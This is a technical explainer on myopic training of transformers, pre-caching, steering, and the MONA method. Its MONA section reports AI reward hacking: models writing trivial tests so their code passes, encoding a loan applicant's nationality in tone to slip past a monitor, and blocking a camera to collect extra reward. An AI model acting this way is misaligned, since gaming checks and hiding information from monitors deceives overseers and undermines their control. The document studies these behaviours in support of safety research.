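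Steering would lower the total loss if the output of $g_1$ determined which case came next. Suppose we sample $z_1$ from $g_1$'s probabilities and let $z_2$ follow from the sample, while still scoring the first prediction against the original data. If $g_1$ puts 90 percent on 0, the hard case comes up one time in ten and the second loss falls to 0.21. The total is then 1.41, lower than the 1.73 from accurate probabilities.

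Training would still have to pass the benefit back to whatever produced the first output. Oesterheld notes that even if $g_2$ received the prediction of $g_1$ in place of the true value, training would not push $g_1$ to help, because only the first loss updates its weights. But the gradient of the second loss could run back through the output of $g_1$ into the encoder $f$, and training could then shape the representation so that $g_1$ produced something useful to $g_2$. A stop-gradient on that output would block that gradient.

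His other example involves a hidden message. Let $z_1$ be the $x$-th Fibonacci number and $z_2$ the next one, and suppose $g_1$ is large enough to compute Fibonacci numbers but $g_2$ is not. For $x = 10$, $z_1$ is 55, and $g_1$ could output 55.0000000000034, with the previous Fibonacci number, 34, in the last digits. Then $g_2$ would only have to add 55 and 34 to get 89. Under teacher forcing this is useless, because $g_2$ receives a plain 55 from the data instead of $g_1$'s output. The extra digits would also make $g_1$'s answer slightly wrong.

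### A test for steering in trained models

In 2022, a team entering the Inverse Scaling Prize, a contest to find tasks on which larger language models do worse, tried to detect steering. They wrote more than 1,000 prompts, each telling a model to choose between an option A and an option B with equal probability. One option was harmless and the other was false or toxic. They measured the probabilities of "A" and "B" as the next token. Since the letters themselves are neutral, they reasoned, a preference for the harmless option's letter would show that the model was avoiding what it would have to write after the other letter.

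Three of the four InstructGPT models tested, which OpenAI fine-tuned to follow instructions, leaned noticeably towards the harmless option. The original GPT-3 models stayed close to even on average, as did the InstructGPT models when both options were harmless or both were toxic. The prompts came from only about 32 pairs of options and 25 templates, so the real uncertainty is larger than the number of prompts suggests.

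The experimenters then realized that a myopic model could produce the same result. The letter "A" stands next to toxic words in the prompt, and a model might have learned to avoid anything close to such words, regardless of what would follow the letter in its answer. They planned a follow-up to compare prompts that require the model to repeat the whole option after its letter with prompts that require only the letter. Stronger steering when the model had to repeat the option would point to non-myopia. They said this experiment was still in progress and gave no results.

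One commenter objected even to that design, using three hypothetical models: one whose prompt says that the AI never says anything offensive, one fine-tuned to imitate the first without the prompt, and one trained by reinforcement learning with a penalty for offensive conversations. The commenter argued that a competent model of any of these kinds would avoid a letter that usually leads to an insult, so we should call either all of them myopic or none. The experimenters replied that the prompt explains the first model's behaviour, but that training on whole completions makes a non-myopic explanation more likely for the other two.

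The commenter seems right that the outputs alone can't settle the matter, because an accurate predictor of a polite speaker's text will steer just as a polite speaker does. The models also differ in what their training rewarded. The InstructGPT models illustrate the difficulty, since OpenAI trained most of those in the test with ordinary supervised learning on human demonstrations and on the models' own samples that human raters had given the top score.

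Suppose a model starts half its samples with "A" and half with "B", and 80 percent of the "A" samples turn offensive, while none of the "B" samples do. If raters discard the offensive samples, only one sixth of the remaining samples start with "A". Next-token training on these samples teaches the model to start with "A" one sixth of the time. The model is still learning to predict its training text accurately, but the raters' filtering has made the frequency of "A" in that text depend on what tends to follow it. Steering could therefore arise without any gradient from later tokens to the choice of letter, though it is unknown whether this explains the measured result.

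### When a model's outputs change its own data

The argument from teacher forcing assumes that the training text doesn't depend on the model's outputs. As janus notes, this assumption weakens when developers train models on text that language models have written or influenced. But text from an older model is still fixed while the new one trains, so a distorted prediction still lowers accuracy without changing any input. Steering needs a loop in which a learner's outputs change its later data and some part of the procedure rewards the improvement.

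Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) studied such loops in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change in a learner's inputs caused by its own behaviour. For example, a news recommender can become more accurate by predicting clicks better or by driving away the readers whose clicks are hard to predict. The second route is an incentive in the sense that it would improve the score. Krueger and colleagues call the incentive hidden if the learner would not learn to take that route more often than chance, even with enough capacity and training.

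They built a small test in which a learner repeatedly predicts two random numbers, both with an average of 0. If it predicts more than 0.5 for one of them, the other becomes exactly 0 at the next step. The loss is the squared error, so the best prediction for any single step is 0 for both numbers. If both normally have a variance of 1, predicting 0 for both gives an average loss of 2 per step. Predicting just over 0.5 for the first raises its average loss to about 1.25 but reduces the loss on the second to 0. A learner that minimised its long-run loss would therefore keep predicting just over 0.5 for one of the numbers.

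Learners trained with ordinary gradient descent almost never made their own data easier, because each update used only the present error. The result changed when Krueger and colleagues added population-based training, which trains many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst 20 percent with copies of the best 20 percent. Learners that happened to make their own data easier scored better and were copied, even though each learner's gradient still used only the present error. Larger populations and more frequent replacement made this behavior more common.

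A second test used a prisoner's dilemma in which an agent plays against its own previous move:

| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 1/2 | 0 |

Defecting always raises the current reward by half a point and lowers the next one by a full point. An agent that counts only the current reward should defect, and a simple policy-gradient method did. But Q-learning, which maintains a running estimate of the reward for each action, kept cooperating about 80 to 90 percent of the time in three of five runs. This happened even though Krueger and colleagues had set the weight on future rewards to zero and did not train a population of agents.

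The cause was a correlation between successive moves in the agent's data. If each action followed cooperation and defection equally often, the average reward would be 0 for defecting and −1/2 for cooperating, and the agent would learn to defect. But an agent that is cooperating now was probably cooperating a moment ago, so its cooperation mostly earns 0. Defection likewise tends to follow defection and earn −1/2. The agent's estimates for the two actions therefore moved close together, and cooperation could persist. Removing future rewards from the objective was not enough to make the agent myopic when it learned from data it had generated.

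Krueger and colleagues proposed a remedy called context swapping, which rotates learners through several copies of the environment so that when one learner changes its environment, a different learner benefits. Context swapping brought results on both tests back near the ordinary level, with some exceptions for small populations. It did not work well in their simulated news recommender, where population-based training improved accuracy but also made users' interests drift faster and further. The simulation was built so that recommendations change users. It therefore shows how selection can amplify that effect, but does not estimate the effect's size on real platforms.

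A developer who repeatedly retrains language models on text that earlier versions influenced, and keeps whichever version scores best, is also selecting among learners, which could in principle reward steering. But a developer chooses among far fewer candidates than there were in these experiments, and each candidate affects only part of the next corpus. The selection pressure toward steering is therefore probably weak compared with the direct pressure on each prediction to be accurate.

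### Reinforcement learning rewards earlier tokens for later results

In reinforcement learning, the loop is part of the method. The model generates a text, its own tokens become its later inputs, and a reward arrives at the end. Write $\pi_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})$ for the probability that the model gives to the token it generated at place $t$, and $R$ for the reward. The basic policy gradient is

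$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}[R] = \mathbb{E}\!\left[ R \sum_{t} \nabla_\theta \ln \pi_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t}) \right].$$

The sum has one term for each generated token, and the same reward $R$ multiplies every term. An early token becomes more likely if texts containing it tend to receive a higher reward at the end. Working out which earlier choices deserve the reward is called credit assignment. This formula does it crudely, by crediting all of them and relying on the average over many samples.

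If a model starts texts with "0" or "1" equally often, and only those starting with "0" receive a reward, always of 1, then a training step on that reward raises the score of "0" by an average of 0.25 times the step size and lowers the score of "1" by the same amount. In next-token training on a corpus where the two starts are equally common, the average gradient on both scores would be zero.

habryka and dxu discuss a case closer to real use, in a dialogue about goal-directed reasoning in language models. A model working on a problem longer than its context window (the stretch of text it can attend to) would do well to restate the problem now and then so that it stays in view. A model trained to imitate people would do this only as often as people do. The dialogue suggests that a few hundred to a thousand examples of reinforcement learning might be enough to teach the habit. That number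 is a guess, but the direction follows from the formula, because a restatement that leads to more correct answers shares in their reward.

OpenAI's o1 and later reasoning models learn in this way to write out long reasoning before an answer, so their training is not consequence-blind. A step of reasoning may be worth writing only because of what it lets the model do later.

Reinforcement learning can teach a model to steer even with stop-gradients in attention, because it doesn't need the off-diagonal gradient to do so. The reward multiplies the gradient of each token's own log probability, so it can influence the choice of an early token without a gradient passing back through attention. If we credited each token only with its own immediate reward, the gradient would still run through attention to earlier hidden states.

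### MONA

In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) try to restore some myopia to reinforcement learning. They are concerned about reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward through behaviour its designers would not want. They call it multi-step when it requires at least two steps and no single step is sufficient, as when an agent disables a check and then exploits its absence.

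The name stands for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent in state $s_i$ learns to choose the action $a_i$ that maximises

$$r(s_i, a_i) + \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{j > i} \gamma^{\,j-i}\, r(s_j, a_j)\right],$$

where $\gamma$ sets the weight of future rewards. MONA drops the sum and puts an approval term in its place, so that the agent maximises $r^I(s_i, a_i) + r^A(s_i, a_i)$. The first term is the immediate reward. The second is an overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be later on. The agent can still learn to prepare for the future, but only in ways whose value the overseer can see in advance.

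Farquhar and colleagues prove that under this objective the agent has no incentive to control any state or reward after the current step, whereas an ordinary agent has an incentive to control all of them. Their proof uses a causal diagram in which, with MONA, no path leads from the current action through a later state to anything the agent maximises. The current action can still influence the current approval, so the agent could gain by misleading the overseer about that action.

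In MONA's language-model experiments, a "step" was a whole response of up to 4,096 tokens, and the reward for the response trained all the tokens in it. MONA therefore removes the incentive to steer later responses, but not the incentive to steer later tokens within the same response.

In one experiment, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then a program to pass them. The reward for the tests depended on whether they were valid and correct, not on how well they covered the problem. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests that its programs could easily pass. Its measured reward was high, but its programs did badly on tests the researchers had held back. With MONA, the measured reward was lower but the programs were better. This held across ten runs of each method. The researchers had prompted the model to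 act as a bad programmer to leave room for improvement, and they think this affected learning in subtle ways.

In another experiment, the model reviewed loan applications. It first rewrote each application to remove the applicant's nationality, and a monitor penalised any mention of it. The model then decided whether to approve the loan using only the rewritten version. The researchers constructed the data so that the correct decision always matched nationality but matched the applicant's cash flow in only 70 percent of cases. A model that could pass nationality to its second step would therefore score better than one that removed it as instructed.

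The model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning learned to do this. In one example, it described a Welsh applicant's expenses favourably, though they nearly equalled her income. For an otherwise identical English applicant, it warned that the same figures left very little disposable income. The tone encoded the applicant's nationality, much as the last digits encoded the extra Fibonacci number in Oesterheld's example, and here training rewarded it. When the researchers changed only the nationality on an application, the model's performance fell sharply, which confirms that nationality affected the decisions. The MONA model reached about the best score possible without using nationality, and the same change did not affect its performance.

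The monitor probably didn't make the message covert. In one experiment, the researchers accidentally reversed the sign of the monitor's penalty, so the model was rewarded for mentioning nationality openly, but it still encoded nationality in the tone. The researchers suspect the model already tended to avoid mentioning nationality before this training began.

The third environment was a small grid in which an agent was supposed to push one box into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in, but an agent that blocks the camera can push in a second box for a second reward. An agent that planned many steps ahead learned to block the camera, while an agent trained with MONA pushed in one box as intended.

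These results depend on where the approval comes from. In the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues also tried basing approval on outcomes. They had a frozen copy of the model make the decision and used the result as approval for the rewrite. The hacking came back because rewrites that influenced the frozen copy earned more approval. If an overseer waited for the final reward and used it as the approval, MONA would become ordinary reinforcement learning.

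The overseer's foresight also limits what the agent can learn, but the agent can do more than imitate. Suppose the approval is the expected future reward if an expert took over after the present action. MONA then trains the agent to choose the best action on that assumption, and by a standard theorem the agent gets at least as much reward on average as the expert. But it will usually get less measured reward than an ordinary agent, and it would be unlikely to find a strategy as surprising as AlphaGo's Move 37, a move in Go that experts at first took for a mistake. For this reason the researchers advised against using MONA on the systems of 2025, and proposed it for future ones whose strategies people can't evaluate. MONA also doesn't prevent hacks that fit into one step, such as writing a program that hard-codes the expected answers to its tests.

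*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, a follow-up by an independent researcher, Heath (2026), examined the grid task. In the data Farquhar and colleagues had released for a neural-network version, the ordinary agent hacked the reward in 91.5 percent of cases and did the intended task in 7.7 percent. The MONA agent never hacked the reward and did the intended task in 99.9 percent. The approval used to train it came from exact knowledge of what the agent should do, which a real overseer would not have, so Heath replaced it with approval from trained classifiers. The best of the resulting agents also never hacked the reward, but it did the intended task only 11.9 percent of the time. Heath trained the agents for at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original work, so they may have avoided hacking only because they had learned so little.

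## How stop-gradients are built into attention

Ordinary backpropagation produces only the sum of all the terms in the gradient grid. We could train myopically by computing the terms separately and adding up only the diagonal ones, but this would be very slow. Wu and colleagues instead place stop-gradients inside the attention step so that the off-diagonal terms never arise, which takes much less computation.

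### The myopic attention step

Myopic training leaves the forward pass unchanged, so the same weights give the same predictions and losses as in an ordinary transformer. But position 7 attends to copies of the hidden states at positions 1 to 6 that have passed through a stop-gradient, while its own hidden state stays attached. In the backward pass, the gradient of the loss on "fish" stops at those copies and continues only through the hidden states at position 7.

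Every layer needs this stop-gradient. If one layer lacked it, the gradient from the loss on "fish" could reach "thanks" in that layer and continue down column 4. In the first layer, the hidden states are embeddings, so the stop-gradient also prevents the loss on "fish" from adjusting the embedding of "thanks" at position 4.

Each hidden state must stay attached to the gradient computation when one position attends to it, but be detached when any other position does. For example, the key and value at "thanks" must pass gradient back when position 4 attends to them, but not when position 7 does. A program could process the positions one at a time and detach each when it is finished, but it would lose the speed that teacher forcing makes possible. Wu and colleagues instead compute two versions of all the keys and values at once.

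Let $X$ be the matrix of hidden states entering a layer, with one row per position, and let $W_Q$, $W_K$ and $W_V$ be the query, key and value matrices of one attention head. The two versions are

$$K = XW_K, \quad V = XW_V, \qquad \tilde K = \mathrm{sg}(X)\,W_K, \quad \tilde V = \mathrm{sg}(X)\,W_V,$$

and the queries are $Q = XW_Q$ as usual. Write $\mathrm{diag}(M)$ for the matrix $M$ with every entry off the diagonal set to zero. Leaving out the causal mask and the division by $\sqrt{d_k}$, the myopic attention step is

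$$A = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(Q\tilde K^\top + \mathrm{diag}\big(Q(K-\tilde K)^\top\big)\right), \qquad \tilde Y = A\tilde V + \mathrm{diag}(A)\,(V-\tilde V).$$

The product $Q\tilde K^\top$ takes the dot product of every query with every detached key. The diagonal term then replaces the detached key with the attached one where a position attends to itself, and the softmax applies to each row separately. The second formula makes the same replacement for the values, and row $i$ of $\tilde Y$ is the resulting weighted average for position $i$.

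Both corrections are zero in the forward pass because $K$ and $\tilde K$ have the same values, as do $V$ and $\tilde V$. They affect only the derivatives, because $\tilde K$ and $\tilde V$, unlike $K$ and $V$, are treated as constants when differentiating with respect to $X$.

In code, with the mask and the scaling put back:

```
def myopic_attention(X):
    Xd = stop_gradient(X)                      # same numbers, no gradient
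    Q, K, V = X @ Wq, X @ Wk, X @ Wv
    Kd, Vd = Xd @ Wk, Xd @ Wv
    scores = Q @ Kd.T + diag(Q @ (K - Kd).T)   # attached key for self only
    A = softmax(causal_mask(scores / sqrt(d_k)))
    return A @ Vd + diag(A) @ (V - Vd)         # attached value for self only
```

The rest of the layer handles each position separately, so it needs no change. The output should equal that of ordinary attention, and the derivative of $\ell_7$ with respect to any hidden state at position 4 should be zero. Checking both would catch most programming errors.

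### Before or after the key and value matrices

In this design, the stop-gradient comes before the multiplication by $W_K$ and $W_V$. The loss on "fish" can't change what the hidden state at "thanks" contains, but it still trains the two matrices that turn this hidden state into a key and a value. Wu and colleagues chose this placement because they count those matrices as part of the computation at the position that reads the key and value.

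Rofin and colleagues credit the method to them but describe a different cut. They write that it is enough to stop gradients "after computing the K and V matrices", except at the current token. The loss on "fish" then doesn't train the hidden state at "thanks" or the matrices applied to it. In the scalar example, where the value is $wh$ and the later loss gave a derivative of −4 on both $w$ and $h$, a cut before the multiplication removes only the derivative on $h$, while a cut after it removes both.

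With the later cut, $W_K$ and $W_V$ learn only from positions attending to themselves, and a position gains little from this because it already holds the information. The query matrix and the matrix that processes the average still learn from reading earlier positions. The model can therefore learn to search among the keys it has, but no gradient trains those keys to be easy for later positions to tell apart.

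A model trained with the later cut could thus do badly either because its earlier positions did not prepare the information or because its later positions did not learn to extract information that was there. The earlier cut avoids the second problem, so it is the better test of what Wu and colleagues call the breadcrumbs hypothesis, that a model can predict almost as well as possible even if each position computes only what its own prediction needs. Because of this difference, myopia gaps measured with the two cuts are not directly comparable.

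### The myopic optimum

Ordinary training is meant to minimise the total loss, but myopic training has a different objective, which is simplest to define when every position has its own copy of the weights. If $\ell_i(\theta_1, \ldots, \theta_i)$ is the expected loss at position $i$, the copies are myopic when each $\theta_i$ minimises $\ell_i$, given the copies before it.

For shared weights, it would not work to minimise the losses over one common $\theta$. That $\theta$ also determines what earlier positions compute, so the minimisation would reward preparation. Wu and colleagues call weights $\tilde\theta$ myopic if

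$$\tilde\theta \in \arg\min_{\theta} \sum_i \ell_i(\tilde\theta, \ldots, \tilde\theta, \theta).$$

Here $\tilde\theta$ computes all the earlier positions, and $\theta$ computes only the position that makes the prediction. The weights are myopic if no other choice of $\theta$ would predict better at that position.

The myopia gap is the total loss of the best myopic weights minus the total loss of the best weights of any kind. It can't be negative, because the weights of any kind include the myopic ones. In practice, researchers train one myopic model and one ordinary model and subtract the ordinary model's loss from the myopic model's, although either model may fall short of its optimum. In *Distillation of 'Do language models plan for future tokens'* (2024), a plain-language summary of the work, a reviewer asked whether training both models on the same number of samples puts the myopic one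 at a disadvantage. One of the researchers replied that they saw no clear way to quantify this, but that any such disadvantage should only make the myopic model look worse. If so, it would make the measured gap too large.

### When myopic training converges

Removing the off-diagonal terms should lead to weights that fit this definition, and Wu and colleagues prove that it does under certain conditions. Let $f(x, y)$ be the sum in the definition, with $x$ for the weights at earlier positions and $y$ for the weights at the present one. A step of myopic training is

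$$y \leftarrow y - \eta\, \nabla_y f(x, y)\big|_{x = y}.$$

The step follows the gradient for the present role only, but the new weights then serve in both roles. The theorem states that for some step size $\eta$ these steps converge to myopic weights if $f$ has three properties:

- It is strongly convex, meaning that it curves upwards by at least some fixed amount in every direction.
- It is smooth, meaning that there is a limit to how fast its gradient can change.
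- It is forward-biased, meaning roughly that the loss depends more on the present weights than on the past ones.

For the exact version of forward bias, let $H_{yy}$ be the matrix of second derivatives with respect to $y$, and $H_{xy}$ the matrix of mixed second derivatives. Their sum must be positive definite wherever $x = y$, and the ratio of its largest to its smallest eigenvalue must stay below some bound.

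An example with a single weight shows why the third condition is needed. Suppose $f(x, y) = (y - x/2 - 1)^2 + x^2$, so the best present weight is $x/2 + 1$. With a step size of 0.1, myopic training moves the weight from 0 to 0.2, then to 0.38, and eventually to 2, which is the best response to itself because $2/2 + 1 = 2$.

Replacing $x/2$ with $2x$ makes the best present weight $2x + 1$, so whenever the weight grows, its target grows twice as much. Training moves the weight from 0 to 0.2, then to 0.44, and the weight keeps growing without limit. Training moves away from the myopic solution at −1. Both functions are strongly convex and smooth, but only the first is forward-biased.

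The proof shows that with forward bias, each training step shrinks the distance between any two starting points by at least a fixed fraction, so repeated steps converge to a single point. At that point, the derivative with respect to $y$ is zero, and by strong convexity no other $y$ would do better given that past.

Wu and colleagues consider forward bias plausible for transformers, because the past affects a prediction only through attention, while the present weights also act through the feed-forward layers. But real networks don't satisfy the theorem's convexity assumption. Swapping two units in a feed-forward layer, along with their connections, gives different weights with exactly the same loss, whereas a strongly convex function has only one minimum. The theorem therefore supports the idea behind myopic training but doesn't guarantee that it works for a real language model.

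Even where the theorem applies, myopic training doesn't always lower the total loss. In the first example, the total $f(y, y)$ is lowest at $y = 0.4$, where it is 0.8. Starting from there, myopic training moves the weight to 2, where the total is 4. Switching an ordinary model to myopic training can make it worse for the same reason.

### The bonus, the malus and the local bonus

The myopia gap combines a gain on present predictions with a loss on later ones. To separate them, Wu and colleagues go through the positions in order, keeping earlier positions myopic, and compare two cases. In the first, the current position is also myopic, and the later positions do the best they can with the result. In the second, the current and later positions together minimise the total loss.

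Going from the second situation to the first changes the loss at the current position by $c_i$, the myopia bonus, and the total loss at later positions by $d_i$, the myopia malus. The bonus is zero or negative, the malus is zero or positive, and the gap is the sum of $c_i + d_i$ over all positions. Under this sign convention, the bonus of 1 in the toy case with one shared number becomes −1.

The gap can be small even when the bonus and malus are both large, as in the example where all of a position's capacity is used for the later prediction. But measuring the two directly would require a separate optimisation for each position, which for a language model means a full training run each time.

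Wu and colleagues therefore define a substitute that starts from a model that has already been through training, with weights $\theta^*$. They call it the local myopia bonus:

$$\hat c(\theta^*) = \max_{\theta} \sum_i \big[\, \ell_i(\theta^*, \ldots, \theta^*) - \ell_i(\theta^*, \ldots, \theta^*, \theta) \,\big].$$

This keeps the trained model's computation at earlier positions and measures how much the predictions could improve if the weights at the present position served only the present prediction. The sign is reversed here, so a positive number means an improvement.

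In the capacity example, the local bonus of 1 reveals preparation that is hard to see from the gap of 0.1. With two separate numbers, the gap of 9 reveals the preparation, but the local bonus is 0 because preparing for the later prediction didn't hurt the present one. Using both measures therefore gives more information than using either alone.

The gap and the local bonus can still both miss pre-caching. In the two-number case where the later position can add a number $c$, $b$ and $c$ only have to add up to 3. If both start at 0, they get equal gradients in ordinary training and end at 1.5 each, so the earlier position does half of the preparation. But the gap is 0 because the later position could have supplied the full 3 itself, and the local bonus is 0 because the earlier position had spare capacity.

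### Designs for comparison

Wu and colleagues also use the myopic attention formula with other choices of $\tilde K$ and $\tilde V$ to build two more kinds of model. They use the first, the local myopic model, to estimate the local myopia bonus. They train this new model from random weights, but in every layer each position takes the keys and values for earlier positions from a frozen copy of an ordinarily trained model. This happens in both training and evaluation, so the new model can't run without the frozen one. The estimated bonus is the frozen model's loss minus the new model's loss.

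Where the gradient is stopped matters here too. In the main text of their paper, the new model receives the frozen model's past hidden states, but in the appendix it receives the frozen model's keys and values. If it receives keys and values, the new model can't learn its own $W_K$ and $W_V$ to apply to the frozen hidden states. The estimate might therefore be lower than the true local bonus, which allows both matrices to change.

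The second is a baseline called the "transformer bigram", which sets all past keys and values to zero. A key of zeros still has a match score of 0, which the softmax turns into a positive weight, so earlier positions take up some of the attention but add nothing to the average. The model can predict only from the current token and its position. Its loss measures how much worse predictions would be without any context, giving a scale for judging the myopia gap.

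To block circuit sharing, Rofin and colleagues use $m$-untied training, which has separate weights before and after a chosen position $m$. Positions on the same side of $m$ still share weights, so features can still spread between them.

They also combine untied and myopic training, and compare the result to a patient whose brain hemispheres can't communicate. They say that the first set of weights then doesn't depend on anything after position $m$. This is true if the cut comes after the key and value matrices. If it comes before them, later losses would still train the first set's $W_K$ and $W_V$. Their claim therefore fits their description of the cut better than it fits the original design.

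| Training | What a position reads from earlier ones | Do later losses reach earlier hidden states? | Can features spread through shared weights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | The model's own states | Yes | Yes |
| Myopic | Detached copies of the same states | No | Yes |
| Local myopic | A frozen model's states | No | Yes |
| "Transformer bigram" | Zeros | No | Yes |
| Untied at $m$ | The model's own states | Yes | Only within each part |
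| Untied and myopic | Detached copies | No | Only within each part |

Myopic training does not prevent breadcrumbs, because they only need information to pass between positions in the forward pass. If recognising a farewell at "thanks" helps the model predict "for", the loss on "for" can train it to do so. Position 7 then receives that information in a detached copy of the hidden state at "thanks", and the loss on "fish" can train position 7 to use it.

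Circuit sharing can still occur because the stop-gradients act on hidden states, while the sharing happens through the weights. If training on the loss for "fish" produces weights that detect the novel's title at position 7, the same weights may also detect it at "thanks", from the first four words.

Monea and colleagues keep the signal from later tokens but send it to different hidden states from the ones that make predictions. After each token of the text, they insert a special token whose only purpose is to predict the next one. Later positions can always read the hidden states of the text tokens, but can read an inserted token's hidden state only while that token is among the most recent 64. The loss applies only at the inserted tokens. This method makes each training step take up to twice as long, but lowers the final loss by 0.04 to 0.07 nats compared with a standard transformer trained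 on the same amount of text.

In such a model, the hidden states of the real tokens receive gradients only through attention. Myopic stop-gradients would block these gradients. The weights would then learn only from their use at the inserted tokens, so anything useful at the real tokens would have to come from circuit sharing.

### Cutting the gradient between segments

Engineers had used detached hidden states before, to save computation. Transformer-XL, which Dai and colleagues introduced in 2019, processes a long text in segments and keeps the hidden states of the previous segment in memory. The survey *Efficient Transformers* (2020) gives its equations. For segment $\tau + 1$, each layer $l$ computes its keys and values from

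$$\tilde h_{\tau+1}^{(l-1)} = \big[\, \mathrm{sg}(h_{\tau}^{(l-1)}) \circ h_{\tau+1}^{(l-1)} \,\big],$$

where $\circ$ joins the two segments end to end. The queries come from the new segment alone. As in the design of Wu and colleagues, the stop-gradient comes before the key and value matrices, so these still learn from reading the old segment.

Within a segment, however, all gradients remain. If we split the example into "So long and thanks" and "for all the fish", the loss on "fish" still trains the computation at "for" and "all", but no longer at "thanks". The split removes 12 of the 21 off-diagonal terms in the grid. Transformer-XL's segments are hundreds of tokens long, so it has plenty of opportunity to learn pre-caching and is not myopic in the sense used here.

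The two designs would be nearly the same if each segment were a single token and the memory held the states of all earlier tokens. Each position would then attend to itself normally and to the detached states of earlier positions. But the program would have to process the tokens one at a time. If it updated the weights along the way, the states in memory would have been computed with older weights.

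Some later designs restore the gradient between segments. *Recurrent Memory Transformer* (2022) replaces the stored hidden states with a few memory tokens, which the model writes in one segment and reads in the next. Gradients pass through these tokens between segments. This is designed to let the loss on a later segment train the model to pre-cache what that segment will need.

Restoring the gradient takes more memory, because backpropagation needs the intermediate results of the earlier computation. *Self Gradient Forcing* (2026) addresses this problem in models that generate long videos piece by piece. An existing method, Self Forcing, detaches the stored keys and values, which saves memory but gives the model no training signal for how it forms them. In the paper's tests, backpropagating through all the stored keys and values exceeded the available memory. The proposed method first generates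 the video without those gradients, then reruns a fixed-length window in a second pass. In that pass, errors in later parts of the video can adjust how the model computes the keys and values of earlier parts.

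## Constructed tasks: when models learn to prepare and when they do not

In ordinary text, it is hard to tell which early computation would help a later prediction, so researchers build artificial tasks in which they know what a model should compute in advance and where it will need the result. If ordinary training produces that computation and myopic training doesn't, the off-diagonal gradient can make a transformer pre-cache. But such a result doesn't measure how much a model trained on English pre-caches, because the researchers designed the data so that preparing would help.

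### A sum of sines

Wu and colleagues built a task that uses numbers instead of tokens. At each of 64 positions, the model receives a random number $x_n$, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and a switch $z_n$, which is 1 with probability $p$ and otherwise 0. The correct output is

$$y_n = \begin{cases} x_n & \text{if } z_n = 0, \\ \sum_{i=1}^{10} \sin(10\, x_{n-i}) & \text{if } z_n = 1. \end{cases}$$

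The model only has to copy its input when the switch is 0, but when the switch is 1 it has to add up ten sines, one for each of the ten previous inputs. The sum leaves out the current input, so the model has no use for $\sin(10x_n)$ at position $n$ but may need it at each of the next ten positions.

The factor of 10 makes $\sin(10x)$ hard to compute because the function completes a cycle each time $x$ grows by about 0.63. For example, its value is 0.14 at $x = 0.3$ and −0.76 at $x = 0.4$.

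A two-layer transformer could solve the task by pre-caching. In layer 1, every position computes $\sin(10x_n)$ from its own input. In layer 2, a position whose switch is 1 attends to the ten positions before it and adds up their sines. Each feed-forward step only has to compute a function of one number. A brute-force method would do nothing useful in layer 1, gather the ten raw inputs in layer 2, and compute the whole sum in one feed-forward step. Wu and colleagues expected the brute-force method to be much less accurate for the same number of weights, because that one step has to compute a function of ten numbers.

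They trained two-layer models with hidden states of 128 numbers on 30 million sequences for each value of $p$, once with ordinary and once with myopic training. They used the Huber loss, which grows with the square of small errors and in proportion to large ones. They divided it by $p$ because the model has to produce a sum at only that fraction of positions and copying is easy. Always answering zero gives a loss of 1.26 on this scale.

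| $p$ | Chance that none of the next ten positions uses a given sine | Ordinary training | Myopic training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 90% | 0.096 | 1.10 |
| 0.1 | 35% | 0.016 | 0.97 |
| 0.3 | 3% | 0.0030 | 1.03 |
| 1 | 0% | 0.0074 | 1.26 |

The ordinary models solved the task almost perfectly, while the myopic ones did little better than answering zero, and no better at $p = 1$. Even when $p$ is 0.01, in the first row, and nine sines in ten are never used, the ordinary model learned to compute them.

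Wu and colleagues looked for the sines with linear probes, which are linear functions trained to predict a property from the hidden states. In the embedding at position $n$, they found only $x_n$ itself. After layer 1, the hidden state also contained $\sin(10x_n)$, but none of the sines from earlier positions. Those appeared after layer 2, all along the same direction in the hidden state, as we would expect if the model had stored their sum. The pre-caching method would produce this pattern. The probes could not have computed the sines themselves, because the probes are linear and the correlation between $x_n$ and $\sin(10x_n)$ is below $10^{-20}$. The myopic model's hidden states looked more like the result of a crude version of the brute-force method.

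Wu and colleagues conclude that a transformer can't do well on this task without pre-caching. That seems too strong, because a two-layer myopic solution exists in principle. In layer 1, each position $n$ could attend to the position before it and compute $\sin(10x_{n-1})$. This is one of the ten terms in that position's own sum, so computing it helps reduce that position's own loss. In layer 2, position $n$ could attend to itself and the nine positions before it and add up their terms, which gives the sines it needs, for inputs $n-1$ back to $n-10$. The terms from earlier positions would be breadcrumbs.

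The measured gap therefore reflects myopic training's failure to find this solution rather than a limit on what a myopic model can compute. Computing one of the ten terms correctly improves a position's own prediction only slightly, which may explain the failure. In ordinary training, up to ten later losses also reward each position for computing the same sine.

### Multiplication and filler tokens

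Multiplication gives a model a different reason to prepare. The digits of the two factors are random, so working on the product while reading the problem helps the model only when it has to write the answer.

Wu and colleagues trained models with the architecture of the smallest GPT-2, which has 124 million weights, on 10 million multiplication problems with factors of up to eight digits. They gave each digit its own token, wrote every number with its last digit first, and padded it with zeros to a fixed length. Padded to four digits, 73 becomes "3 7 0 0". An answer counted as correct only if every digit was right.

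| Digits in first × second factor | Ordinary training | Myopic training |
|---|---|---|
| 3 × 8 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 4 × 5 | 1.00 | 0.70 |
| 4 × 8 | 0.99 | 0.26 |
| 7 × 4 | 0.96 | 0.60 |
| 8 × 4 | 0.51 | 0.41 |

The easiest problems don't need pre-caching, or at least not enough to affect accuracy noticeably. Both kinds of model failed on almost all problems with two eight-digit factors. The large gaps in accuracy were on problems of intermediate difficulty, such as 0.99 versus 0.26 for a four-digit number times an eight-digit one.

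Accuracy also depended on the order of the factors. When the eight-digit number came first, the ordinary model's accuracy fell to 0.51, while the myopic model's rose to 0.41. One possible explanation, which Wu and colleagues did not test, is that the ordinary model does part of the multiplication as it processes the second factor. If that factor has eight digits, the model can spread the work over eight positions, multiplying the four-digit number by one digit at each. With the factors swapped, it has only four such positions and must multiply the eight-digit number by one digit at each.

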